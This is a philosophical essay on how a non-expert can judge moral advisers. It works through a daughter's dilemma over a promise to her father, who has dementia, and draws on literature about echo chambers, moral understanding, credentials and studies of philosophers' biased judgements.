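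The method can also make a poor judge worse. Pierson worried that people with bad moral judgement would choose advisers who share it. Nguyen adds that such advisers will then strengthen the mistakes that led people to choose them. An enraged racist may pick a more fanatical racist as his adviser, and a selfish person may find that Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness as a virtue, expresses his own views clearly and convincingly. Judith's friend would be just as impressed if her own intuitions were terrible and Judith explained them beautifully.

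Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber. A person falls into one when he relies on experts to check his beliefs, uses those same beliefs to choose the experts, and has no independent way of discovering that he or they are wrong. This can happen even if nobody is deceiving him and he consults widely, keeps an open mind, and thinks hard about what he hears, because his bad judgement still determines which advisers seem sensible to him.

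One possible remedy is to stop choosing and let everyone's opinion count. The philosopher Bert Baumgaertner tried this in computer models of people exchanging beliefs. Nguyen reports that it helped only in models where people with more accurate beliefs were also more confident. Otherwise, the process spread whichever beliefs people held most stubbornly. This is discouraging because confidence seems a poor guide to accuracy on moral questions.

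Nguyen's conclusion that runaway echo chambers are inevitable on cognitive islands seems too pessimistic for morality, and one of his own examples suggests why. A man knows that he often misjudges what is racially offensive, so he asks his friend Jed about a Halloween costume. Jed calls it insensitive. The man can't see the problem, but he wears something else because he has found Jed clear-sighted about other moral matters. His judgement about those matters has led him to someone who can correct his judgement about race.

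A person whose moral judgement is bad throughout cannot escape the problem this way, and neither can someone who tests advisers only on the question he gets wrong. The daughter should therefore look at how Marsh and Okoro judge other cases, especially ones that do not involve parents or promises. If she chooses the adviser whose argument about the promise she likes best, she may just be choosing the answer she already wanted.

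### Credentials and moral theory

A credential would let the daughter rely on other people's assessments instead of her own. Philosophers including Eric Vogelstein have debated whether anyone could hold credentials as a moral expert. Ethics has no credential that everyone accepts, and Nguyen thinks it cannot have one, because people with different moral outlooks will pick different experts. A community whose members broadly agree could still have its own credential, but it would be useful only to someone who has reason to trust that community.

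A doctorate in moral philosophy is evidence that someone can explain moral theories and controversies. Watson and Guidry-Grimes (2018), in *Moral Expertise*, distinguish this ability from living a morally good life and from helping other people make better moral decisions. The daughter needs someone who can help her decide, and a person can have that ability without being able to explain moral theories, or the reverse.

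Watson and Guidry-Grimes illustrate the difference with cases that hospital ethicists face. In one, a 45-year-old man has refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg, although the operation would probably extend his life. He is now so ill that it is unclear whether he can still make the decision. His wife says he wants to live and begs the surgeon to operate, but his son says he would rather die than be disabled. Philosophers in a seminar could stipulate what he really wants and ask whether his refusal still counts, but a hospital ethicist has to help people decide while his wishes are still in dispute.

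A credential that certified experience with such cases as well as training in ethics would be more useful to the daughter than a purely academic one. But it would not show that an adviser's past advice had been right unless the people who awarded it could judge that themselves.

The daughter also should not count a credential and a good performance as two independent pieces of evidence. If Okoro's examiners awarded her doctorate because she argued well, hearing her argue well mostly confirms what the doctorate already showed.

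Cholbi argues in his 2018 chapter that a moral expert must know the correct moral theory, which is a more demanding requirement than having credentials. If utilitarianism is true, for example, a moral expert has to be a utilitarian and appeal to utilitarianism in her advice.

Cholbi is replying to Dien Ho, who points out that physicists can be experts even though two of their fundamental theories, quantum mechanics and general relativity, are incompatible. Ho also notes that people often settle moral disagreements without mentioning any theory. Cholbi answers that people can accept a scientific theory because it predicts what they observe, but a moral theory has to explain why an action is right. He adds that people seek out moral experts when the moral judgements they share don't settle the question. They then disagree about the judgements that play the role of observations, and they need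 to know which principles apply and why.

This account convincingly explains why the daughter would want more than a verdict, but it does not show that only people with the correct theory can be reliable. Kantians and utilitarians agree about many cases, and someone with a mistaken theory may still have excellent judgement about families and illness, and so could be a moral expert.

Cholbi's requirement would also be very hard for the daughter to apply, because finding out which moral theory is correct is harder than finding out whether her promise binds her. He does not expect her to do this, and suggests instead that listeners distrust an adviser who shows signs of poor theoretical grounding, such as contradicting himself, being unable to say why he treats similar cases differently, or being unable to answer basic objections. He calls an inability to give any theoretical account of one's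 advice a "red flag". But he concedes that supporters of rival theories may pass these tests equally well.

The tests are therefore better at exposing bad advisers than at identifying good ones. Suppose that real moral experts avoid obvious contradictions in a conversation 95% of the time, and that other people who have studied the arguments do so 80% of the time. Avoiding contradiction then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which barely changes the odds that an adviser is an expert. A contradiction gives a ratio of 0.05/0.20, which divides those odds by four.

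Even the red flags can mislead, because the daughter could reject the best judge she meets for lacking a theory. Cholbi discusses the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's particularism, which holds that a consideration that counts in favour of an action in one situation may not do so in another, so moral knowledge does not consist of general principles. If Dancy is right, an excellent judge may have no principle to offer the daughter and may be unable to justify the advice by comparing it with other cases. Cholbi does not say whether particularism is true, but says that a moral expert of this kind would have trouble showing non-experts that they should trust her.

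### Two equally skilled opponents

Suppose Marsh and Okoro pass every test the daughter can apply. Both are consistent and know the literature, and each replies thoughtfully to everything the other says, but they still disagree at the end of the evening.

If the two advisers are equally reliable, their opinions cancel out when they disagree. Suppose each is right about such questions nine times out of ten. If they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be that one. Their answers therefore give the daughter no new reason to favor either side.

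Frequent disagreement among people who argue this well would also limit how reliable they can be as advisers, and so how strongly their skill can indicate that they are right. Suppose two such advisers gave opposite answers to half of the yes-or-no moral questions they discussed. They would average 50% correct on those questions, because one of them would always be wrong. Even if they were right every time they agreed, they would average only 75% overall.

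The daughter could be mistaken in thinking that the advisers are evenly matched. She counts replies and notices evasions, but a better judge might see that one of Marsh's replies missed the point. If the argument looks like a draw to her, she cannot tell from her evidence which adviser is the better judge, but one of them could still be much better.

Their performances can still help her in other ways. She can be fairly confident that neither has overlooked a simple objection, and she now knows that they disagree about whether the father's refusal lapsed. She can also see what each answer would commit her to. Marsh has to accept that a man can hold his daughter to a plan that may now make him less happy as well as ruining her health. Okoro has to accept that people have very little power to decide in advance how others will treat them once they have dementia.

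The daughter may find one of these consequences much harder to accept than the other. If so, the debate has given her a direct reason to prefer one answer, although she still doesn't know which adviser is the better judge. She would be relying on her own moral judgement, but about a narrower question than the one she brought to them, on which she may reasonably trust herself more. If she still can't decide between the consequences, how well Marsh and Okoro argued gives her no reason to follow one of them over the other.

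## Explaining well as a sign of moral understanding

Since Marsh and Okoro argued to a draw, the daughter might consider how well each of them explains their answer instead of counting replies. An adviser who can explain why the promise binds her seems to understand something that one who can only give a verdict does not. The daughter could use Hills's account of this kind of understanding as a list of things to look for.

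### Hills's six abilities

Hills set out the account in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). It concerns understanding why p, where p is a moral claim such as "eating meat is wrong". Let q be the reason why p is true, for instance that modern farming is cruel. A person who understands why p believes p, believes that q is why p, and in suitable circumstances can do six things:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why p;
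2. explain why p in her own words;
3. work out from q that p is true, or probably true;
4. do the same in a similar case, reaching p′ from q′;
5. supply the right explanation, q, once she knows that p;
6. supply the right explanation, q′, once she knows that p′.

Hills thinks that each of the six abilities is necessary for understanding why p, and she suspects that together they are enough, as long as p is true and q really is why p. That condition makes understanding factive, so nobody can understand why p if p is false. Marsh and Okoro contradict each other about the promise, so at most one of them understands why their answer is right, even if both explain their answers well.

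Moral understanding, as Hills describes it, is worth having because it helps a person judge correctly in new situations and do the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but on Hills's view his action lacks moral worth because he isn't responding to what makes it right. For the same reason, Hills thinks a virtuous person will usually want to work moral questions out for herself.

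Using the six abilities to choose an adviser is a further step, though it has some support. Croce (2019) writes in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity* that philosophers who disagree about what moral understanding is seem to agree that a good moral adviser must have it. But even if all good advisers have it, a stranger may be unable to detect it.

### Trying the six abilities on Okoro

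Suppose the daughter uses the list to test Okoro. The claim p is that the promise no longer binds her. Okoro's q is that the father's refusal lapsed when he could no longer understand it, and that nursing him at home would ruin the daughter's health.

To test the first ability, the daughter could have her brother give his rambling defence of moving their father, and then ask Okoro to put it in order. She would learn whether Okoro restated it fairly and noticed any missing steps, but not whether the brother's explanation was correct, because a person can follow a bad explanation well.

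The second ability is easier to observe. Okoro can try to give her explanation again without the word "lapsed", or to find a different example for the daughter's aunt. If she can only repeat the same three sentences, that counts against her. If she rephrases them easily, she may have worked the argument out herself, or she may have heard it often enough to paraphrase it.

Okoro announced her conclusion at the start, so the daughter can hardly watch her work it out from the reasons, and can only check whether the steps seem to connect. Okoro may have settled on the answer first and looked for reasons afterwards. If so, the daughter has learned that Okoro can defend the conclusion, but not that Okoro could have reached it from the reasons alone.

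The daughter needs another case to test the fourth ability. A neighbour promised his mother that he would never sell her house. She now has dementia and no longer recognises it, and the sale would pay for better care. Okoro says that he may sell, which fits what Okoro said about the father. Then the daughter asks about a man who promised to bury his father beside his mother. That father is dead and understands nothing, so Okoro must either say that this promise has lapsed too or explain the difference. The daughter can observe whether Okoro reaches verdicts unaided and whether they fit together. But whether two cases are alike in the ways that matter is itself a moral question, and the daughter can check Okoro's verdicts only where she already trusts her own.

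The fifth ability causes the most trouble. Suppose a third adviser, Lind, agrees with Okoro's conclusion but explains it differently: the father would have released his daughter from the promise if he had foreseen what his illness would do to her. Both explanations sound sensible, but if only one gives the real reason, then only one of these two advisers has the ability, and the daughter cannot tell which.

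The daughter does better with the sixth if she picks a case whose answer she is sure of. She is certain that it would be wrong to move her father just to rent out his room, and she asks Okoro why. Okoro says that the rent is too small a gain to outweigh the promise. The daughter can compare this with what Okoro said earlier. If the promise still counts for something against the rent, it cannot have lapsed completely along with the refusal. Okoro might reply that a promise can lose much of its force without losing all of it. Okoro's position would then be consistent, though it could still be wrong.

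In all six, the daughter can observe that Okoro gave an explanation and that it sounded good, but Hills requires the explanation to be right. An adviser with a mistaken but carefully worked-out view could do as well as Okoro at every stage. The exercise can still help expose an adviser who has picked up a reason somewhere and can only repeat it.

Even the right explanation doesn't guarantee good advice. Dishaw (2024) calls the view that moral understanding is a kind of understanding why the "explanatory picture". He describes a hedge fund manager who understands perfectly well why price gouging would be wrong, but gives this no weight and concludes that he should do it anyway. Dishaw counts this as a failure of moral understanding. An adviser with the same failing could explain well why it would be wrong to break the promise, and then advise the daughter to break it.

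### Knowing right from wrong

Some philosophers think Hills makes understanding too much like skill in reasoning. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong. People can exercise it by reasoning, but also by perceiving a situation well or by drawing on experience. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, also holds that understanding why an action is wrong amounts to knowing why it is wrong.

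The two sides disagree about one of Hills's examples. Mary has thought hard about vegetarianism, and she tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her. If Mary is right, Eleanor now knows why eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't know what to say about fish, or about animals raised in better conditions. Hills concludes that Eleanor has knowledge without understanding. Sliwa replies that Eleanor simply knows less than Mary. For instance, she may not know why the farming is cruel, because she knows little about how farmers keep and slaughter animals. On Sliwa's view, a person understands why p when she knows enough about why p, and how much is enough depends on the context.

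This dispute makes little difference to someone questioning Eleanor, because she won't know what to say when asked about fish, whether she lacks a special grasp of the reason or just lacks further knowledge.

Hills also argues that a person can understand something she doesn't know. She imagines a class whose history textbooks are nearly all wrong. One pupil happens to get the only accurate copy, reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths, and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks the pupil doesn't know why Stalin was evil, because she got the accurate book by luck, but still understands why he was. Sliwa denies this. She compares the pupil to someone who looks at an apple-shaped box and believes there is an apple in front of her. There is one inside the box, but she doesn't see it. Sliwa adds that it sounds contradictory to say "I understand why Stalin was evil, and I don't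 know why Stalin was evil."

Whoever is right, the lucky pupil would explain her view exactly as a well-informed pupil would. An explanation does not show how the speaker learned the facts in it. If Okoro says that people with dementia usually settle into a home within weeks, the daughter should ask where Okoro learned this, even if the rest of the explanation is excellent.

Sliwa distinguishes the capacity for moral understanding from particular instances of it, and this distinction matters more for the daughter. Someone may have the capacity and still fail to understand why the death penalty is wrong, because she has seen misleading evidence about how it works. Okoro's good answers about the neighbour's house and the rented room suggest she has the capacity. But the daughter needs Okoro to understand this particular promise, and the capacity doesn't guarantee that.

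If Sliwa is right about what moral understanding is, explaining is only one sign of it. The daughter should also give weight to advisers who have been through something similar. A man who moved his own mother into a home may have learned how much such a promise matters without being able to explain it. But his experience, like the nurse's, is easier to check than his judgement.

### Understanding without truth

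Other philosophers give up the requirement that p be true. On a non-factive account, a person can understand a moral theory, or the reasons for a course of action, even if the theory is false or the action wrong. In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce think this fits one common picture of the moral expert, which they call the epistemic authority account. Such an expert helps people think through hard cases without claiming to know the one correct answer. She meets criteria much like Singer's, and she also sees how things look to others, avoids bias and is willing to change her mind.

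A novice can observe most of these qualities to some extent, so the test becomes easier to apply. Marsh and Okoro could now both pass, since two people can understand opposite answers in this sense. But passing would no longer imply that an adviser is right. It would show only weak moral expertise, meaning a thorough knowledge of the arguments, and the daughter already has two advisers who have that.

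In *Moral Expertise and Moral Understanding*, Severini combines non-factive understanding with a sentimentalist view, on which moral understanding consists at least partly in something other than belief. She wants an account of moral expertise that does not depend on objective moral facts. She uses it to explain why people are suspicious of moral testimony, which can pass on knowledge but not understanding.

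If feeling is part of moral understanding, the daughter should consider both what Okoro says about the father's situation and whether she seems moved by it. An adviser who explained the case perfectly but showed no sign of caring what happened to the father would look worse on this view than on Hills's. Cholbi has argued on other grounds that, other things being equal, we would not trust an expert who seems unmoved by her own advice. But concern is about as hard to verify as understanding, and a person can feel strongly and still judge badly.

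### Good judges who cannot explain

Sliwa's main challenge to Hills is the example of Julie, who is honest, caring and kind. Julie does the right thing in whatever situation she meets, because she responds to the features that matter. But when people ask her why, she shrugs and says that it's just the right thing to do, or that it would be unkind not to help. Sliwa thinks Julie has deep moral understanding. If so, the second of Hills's abilities is not necessary for it, and an adviser could fail the daughter's test while being the best judge she has met.

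Whether Julie lacks anything depends partly on what moral virtue requires. Croce distinguishes intellectualists, who hold that a fully virtuous person can explain why she acts as she does, from anti-intellectualists, who hold that she need only be reliably disposed to do the right thing for the right reasons. Hills is an intellectualist, so she can say that Julie is only partly virtuous. Croce finds it more natural to count Julie as a moral exemplar, someone whose goodness others admire and try to imitate. Conversely, he thinks that someone may be very good at explaining complicated ideas and still fail to see how a reason bears on a case that touches their own interests or prejudices.

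Both sides could agree that Julie judges well, which is what the daughter cares about. Suppose six in ten good judges can explain their judgements well, and four in ten poor judges can. A good explanation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a failure to explain has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Neither changes the odds that someone is a good judge by much. If these figures are anywhere near right, Cholbi was too harsh in calling an inability to give a theoretical account of one's advice a red flag.

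The skilled-agent model of moral expertise gives a reason to expect people like Julie. On this model, moral expertise is a practical skill, like skiing. A person could learn all the theory of skiing and still be unable to ski. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce trace the model to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus describe how the moral skill might develop. A child learns a simple rule, such as never to lie, then learns an exception for cases in which the truth would seriously hurt someone, and after long practice responds well without consulting any rule. The philosopher Matt Stichter adds that experts who have reached this stage often cannot say how they knew what to do.

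On the same model, the daughter has reason to expect some explanation in a case like hers. According to the Dreyfuses, experts act intuitively in familiar situations but fall back on principles and deliberation when they meet a new kind of problem. An adviser who deliberated about the promise should remember some of what she considered. A nurse who has seen dozens of families make this decision may not have deliberated at all, so her silence is easier to excuse than that of an adviser facing such a case for the first time.

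Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce see two problems with the skilled-agent model. First, someone may smoothly follow their society's moral code, and their neighbours may admire them for it, even though the code is unjust. Second, when people disagree about what is right, someone who cannot give reasons has little to offer those who disagree with her. The daughter faces both problems with Julie. If Julie says only that moving the father would be unkind, the daughter cannot tell whether Julie is seeing something important or repeating what people in her town have always thought about care homes.

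They conclude that there is more than one kind of moral expert. Skilled agents show others how to behave in everyday life, and epistemic authorities help people through complicated cases with conflicting reasons. They reject the idea that a moral expert must be both, because very few people would qualify. The daughter's problem looks like one for an epistemic authority. But on their account, this kind of expert helps the person who asked see the options and the reasons for them more clearly, and that person still makes the decision.

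### When the listener cannot see the reasons

Julie fails the test because she gives hardly any explanation. A good judge can also fail because her listener does not appreciate the explanation she gives. The philosopher Karen Jones, whom Hills quotes, describes Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism and racism but is bad at noticing them. He recognises blatant cases, and he can sometimes see that a subtler one is sexist after someone explains why. In other cases, women call a man sexist and Peter can't see their reasons, or he sees what they are pointing to but not why it is evidence of sexism. Jones thinks he should have been willing to accept their word.

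If Peter trusted only people whose explanations convinced him, he would reject these women's judgment where he most needs it. Their explanations sound weak to him because he is bad at noticing what they notice.

Peter has some evidence that the fault is his. He has sometimes seen that a remark was sexist only after someone explained it, so when an explanation doesn't convince him, he can reasonably suspect that he is missing something again. He also knows that the women have more experience of being the target of such remarks. The daughter has no such history, so if Marsh's explanation seems weak to her, she cannot easily tell whether it is weak or whether she is failing to see its force, as Peter may be.

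### What people expect from a moral expert

Many people may not be looking mainly for explanations anyway. Schmittat and Burgmer ran four small studies of what people think a moral expert is like. In the first, 47 American online workers described moral experts in their own words, and the researchers divided these definitions into 54 statements. The largest group, with 17 statements, was roughly that a moral expert knows right from wrong, which is close to Sliwa's definition. Eleven statements mentioned knowledge or wisdom, and only four mentioned skill in making decisions. None of the researchers' categories was about explaining or arguing well.

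When these participants listed characteristics of moral experts, about a third of their answers described a morally good person, and many others described care for people, such as empathy or selflessness. When asked for examples, they named religious figures most often (39 of 116 answers), followed by people in law and law enforcement (24) and social workers (19). They named philosophers eight times. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated a philosophy degree 5.1 and an excellent knowledge of human nature 7.8. Only 38% were sure that moral expertise is real expertise.

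The second study compared moral experts with experts of other kinds. The researchers recruited 203 people online, asked each to picture one kind of expert, and kept the answers of 192 who pictured a suitable one. The averages below are on a nine-point scale, where higher numbers mean participants associated the trait more strongly with that kind of expert.

| Trait | Moral | Medical | Science | Philosophy |
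|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous character | 7.41 | 6.79 | 6.65 | 6.43 |
| Concern for others | 7.66 | 7.15 | 6.56 | 6.52 |
| Formal qualifications | 6.82 | 8.00 | 7.96 | 6.72 |
| Deliberative thinking | 6.53 | 7.41 | 7.72 | 6.40 |

Participants associated virtuous character with moral experts more than with any other group. They expected about as much careful thinking and formal training from moral experts as from philosophers, but better character and more concern for others.

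Schmittat and Burgmer also surveyed 27 German judges, because the public had named legal professionals as moral experts. The judges were lukewarm about whether moral expertise exists, and on average rated themselves 3.6 out of 9 as moral experts. In the last study, nearly 300 people divided 100 points between virtuous character and formal qualifications. They gave character 58 points for a moral expert and 32 for a medical expert.

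Julie might fare better with people who have these expectations than she does on Hills's list. The two researchers also cite a study in which children preferred moral advice from a person who could understand emotions to advice from a machine with superior intelligence. But character is not much easier to verify than understanding. The daughter could learn from Okoro's friends that Okoro is patient and honest, but patient, honest people still disagree about promises like this one.

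The studies also don't show how people would choose between real advisers, because participants described an ideal and were not given two advisers to choose between. Someone who says she wants a kind and honest adviser may still, when facing a deadline, follow the one whose explanation she found easiest to accept. The researchers also acknowledge that some participants may have been thinking of a moral coach, who gives good advice, and others of a moral virtuoso, who behaves exceptionally well.

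## Whether people who argue well judge moral questions better

Okoro's skill in argument is a sign of good judgement only if people who argue well about moral questions also tend to answer them correctly. Schmittat and Burgmer's participants did not seem to assume this, since they rated a philosophy degree well below a knowledge of human nature. Some eminent philosophers denied it. A. J. Ayer thought it was a mistake to look to moral philosophers for guidance, and C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. Peter Singer argued against Ayer and Broad in a short article.

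### Training, concepts and time

Singer (1972), in *Moral Experts*, begins with the societies people live in. If a society's moral code were perfect and undisputed, a good person could simply follow it. Where the code is flawed or silent, a good person has to work out what to do, and Singer thinks some people are better equipped for this than others:

1. Working out a moral question takes information, a sense of which information matters, a way of combining it with one's basic moral views, and care that one's own wishes do not bias the result.
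2. All of this is difficult, and it is easier for someone who knows moral concepts and arguments and has plenty of time.
3. So such a person will probably reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone without these advantages.
4. Moral philosophers have these advantages.
5. So moral philosophers will probably reach soundly based conclusions more often than most people.

Gilbert Ryle objected that telling right from wrong is a matter of caring about it, so an honest man isn't an expert at anything. Singer replies that honesty is often simple until it conflicts with something else. For example, someone overpaid by a rich man might have to decide whether to tell him or give the money to famine relief. Caring about doing right isn't enough to settle that, and plenty of well-meaning people have been badly misguided.

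Singer says that someone wondering whether to eat meat would, with more facts, have a better chance of "the right decision, or at least a soundly based decision". The weak point is the phrase "soundly based", because a careful person who combines accurate facts with a mistaken moral view may reach a conclusion that follows from that view but is wrong. People can also get the facts Singer mentions, about animal suffering, human health and food supplies, without consulting a philosopher.

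### Better-prepared selves

Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, argues directly that philosophers are more often right. He suspects that people resist the idea of moral experts because they dislike the thought of deferring to somebody else, so he starts with a person nobody minds deferring to:

1. Someone who prepares for a moral decision, by gathering facts, comparing similar cases, looking for bias and talking to people she respects, is more likely to answer correctly at the end than at the beginning.
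2. Moral philosophers' advantages over the average person, on moral questions generally, are at least as great as the prepared person's advantages over her earlier self.
3. So moral philosophers are more likely than the average person to answer moral questions correctly.

Lohmar supports the first premise by arguing that preparing would otherwise be pointless, and that people can often name afterwards what they had missed. He supports the second with the advantages Singer lists, such as training and time, and adds that philosophers have colleagues who raise objections.

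Lohmar also imagines an average person becoming a philosopher in stages. She is wondering how much to give to charity, and she already knows as much as any philosopher about what charities do. First she gets some of the best hours of her week to think about the question, then the literature and the skill to assess it, and finally colleagues who criticise her view until it stands up to their objections. Lohmar thinks each stage makes her significantly more reliable. Since her factual knowledge hasn't changed, the improvement must be in her moral judgement.

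Lohmar adds that ordinary people do somewhat better than chance on moral questions, to show that people who argue well are good enough to count as experts. He doesn't claim that philosophers are as reliable as doctors or engineers, and suggests that economists and psychologists may be a fairer comparison.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that reflection is useless, since few people who deliberate think it is useless. It helps the daughter less, because Lohmar compares philosophers with the average person, and after weeks of worrying about her promise she is no longer average on this question. He also accepts that the gains from further hours of thought shrink quickly. The sense of having improved is poor evidence too, because someone whom a clever friend has talked into a worse view will also remember her old view as naive. Lohmar answers that people expect the improvement beforehand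 and that outsiders find it plausible. But these are all opinions about whether reflection helps, and none comes from checking anyone's answers.

### Order and wording

Psychologists and philosophers have checked whether philosophers' answers stay the same when something irrelevant changes. Ordinary people's verdicts on imaginary cases often change when this happens. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, some philosophers responded with an "expertise defence", which says that results from untrained people cannot simply be extended to trained philosophers. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) say that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less influenced by irrelevant factors.

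Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested philosophers and non-academics on cases that included the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can flip a switch to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In another, he can save the five only by pushing someone into its path. Among philosophers, 54% judged the two acts equally good or bad when the switch version came first, compared with 73% when the push version came first. The figures for non-academics were 53% and 68%, so the order affected both groups about equally.

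For a later study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, the same researchers recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. To encourage careful judgment, they told a random half to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the others.

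Everyone rated the switch case and either the push case or a "drop" case, in which the bystander pulls a lever that drops a person into the trolley's path. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift from the good side of neutral to the bad side. The effect is fairly large, at about 0.62 standard deviations. People who had just condemned pushing or dropping someone seem to have judged the switch more harshly to be consistent.

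Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. The safe programme saves 200 for certain, and the risky one has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, and others read the same outcomes described by how many would die.

| Judgement | Group | First condition | Second condition |
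|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the two trolley cases the same | Ethics specialists | 26% (switch first) | 56% (switch second) |
| Rated the two trolley cases the same | Other philosophers | 42% (switch first) | 52% (switch second) |
| Chose the risky programme | Philosophers | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| Chose the risky programme | Other academics | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |

The ethics specialists look worse than their colleagues in this comparison, but there were only 99 of them, and the difference could be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that reflection reduced the effects. They also found no sign that the effects were smaller among philosophers who already knew the problems, claimed expertise on them, or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

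In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also seemed to change which general principles philosophers accepted, but this effect did not appear in the larger study. The principle tested was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who saw the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw the push case first. In the larger study, the figures were 59% and 62%.

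The wording effect may also be partly reasonable. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second disaster each person read about, but answers to that one were much closer to an even split. They allow that the responses might be rational for some other reason. Their results surprised them, and they still doubt that the order of the cases would change the mind of a philosopher like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote a classic paper on the trolley problem.

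Other work also gives little support to the idea that philosophers judge moral questions better. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found that philosophers judged a scenario differently depending on whether it described them or somebody else as acting. Non-philosophers' judgments shifted about as much, but in the opposite direction. In *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, Rini writes that the idea that philosophers are less prone to bias "so far seems dubious".

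### What a shifting answer shows

There is no agreed list of correct answers to moral questions, so these experiments measure consistency and bias and cannot measure truth directly. Their results still limit how reliable the participants can be. If the specialists' figures hold for ethics specialists in general, at least 30 in every 100 would change their answer to "are these two cases morally alike?" when the order of the cases was reversed. The order does not affect whether the cases are alike, so each of those 30 would be wrong in one of the two orders. Even if the other 70 were always right, the group would average at most 85% correct.

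The other 70 can't all be right, because some call the cases alike in either order and others never do. If the cases are different, the specialists were right 74% of the time in one order and 44% in the other, an average of 59%. If the cases are alike, they were right 41% of the time on average.

These figures are rough, since they come from a small group and equal scores are a crude way of saying that two acts are morally alike. They also come from a puzzle that philosophers discuss because it is hard. Opinions about pushing the man hardly moved, averaging 5.5 when that case came first and 5.2 when it came second, so clearer cases may be much less vulnerable to order effects. The daughter's question seems closer to the hard cases. Okoro might judge the promise differently if the father's case came just after one in which a family had ignored a patient's wishes.

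Passing such a test would not show that someone judges well. A bigot whose verdicts never varied would pass easily.

A bias shared by experts and novices makes both less reliable, but the experts may still be more reliable than the novices, so the bias doesn't show that training is worthless. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi collects studies in which judges, doctors and other professionals have much the same biases as novices, and concludes that nobody has justified treating expert opinion as evidence. That conclusion is too strong, because a doctor whose choice of treatment depends partly on how the risks are worded still knows far more about the disease than her patient does. The same could be true of philosophers, but there is much less evidence that they know more than other people about what is right than there is that doctors know more about disease.

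### Finding reasons for what one already believes

Skill in argument could be part of the problem. If Okoro settled on her answer first and looked for reasons afterwards, her skill would have helped her find a good principle to support it whether or not the answer was right.

Philosophers may be more inclined than other people to revise their principles to fit their latest verdicts, even when an experimenter has influenced those verdicts. The experiments offer some support for this. In the larger study, 32% of philosophers who had read about the drop said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was morally better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. The other academics showed no detectable shift. The evidence is mixed, though, because the effect of order on responses to the doctrine of double effect did not reappear.

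Philosophers' conduct is weaker evidence of the same kind. If moral reflection often changed people's minds, we might expect ethicists to behave differently from their colleagues. As *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* describes, Schwitzgebel and Rust assumed that voting is a duty and searched the voting records of five American states for professors' names. Ethicists seem to vote about as often as comparable professors. The researchers also asked philosophers outside ethics whether ethicists behave better than other people, about the same, or worse, and the answers split roughly evenly. But people can see what they ought to do and fail to do it, so ethicists may have excellent judgement even if they behave like everyone else.

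Lohmar accepts that philosophers may be especially good at confirming their own opinions when they think alone. He expects argument with colleagues to correct this, because colleagues will look for flaws the author missed. That seems right about many flaws, provided some of the colleagues disagree. If they all share a starting point, they have little reason to attack it.

### Valid arguments and true premises

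There is stronger evidence that philosophers reason well than that they judge moral questions well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study by Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. They also cite a study by Livengood and colleagues in which philosophers did better on short mathematical problems whose obvious answers are wrong.

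Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, builds on this difference. He cites Prinzing and Vazquez's recent finding that studying philosophy predicts stronger reasoning skills. Good reasoners may be more likely to choose philosophy, but he points out that philosophers would be just as useful either way. He suspects that the biases Schwitzgebel and Cushman found affect philosophers' substantive moral judgements more than their ability to see what follows from what.

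Mintz-Woo describes weak experts as people who can argue validly from several moral positions that might be correct, and strong experts as people who can argue soundly from the correct one. An argument is valid if its premises support its conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. Unlike Singer, he does not count having time to think as a mark of expertise. An expert cook works faster than a beginner, and if two people reach the same conclusion from the same starting point, the one who took longer is not more expert.

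Mintz-Woo thinks moral philosophers are well placed to be weak experts. He argues that they can be useful even if they aren't strong experts, but he does not try to show that they never are.

Valid reasoning guarantees a true conclusion only when the premises are true. An adviser who never makes a logical mistake might still rely on false premises. If each of the adviser's arguments rests on three independent premises, and each premise is 90% likely to be true, all three are true about 73% of the time. If each is 70% likely, that falls to about 34%. The arguments could sound equally good in both cases because the logic is the same.

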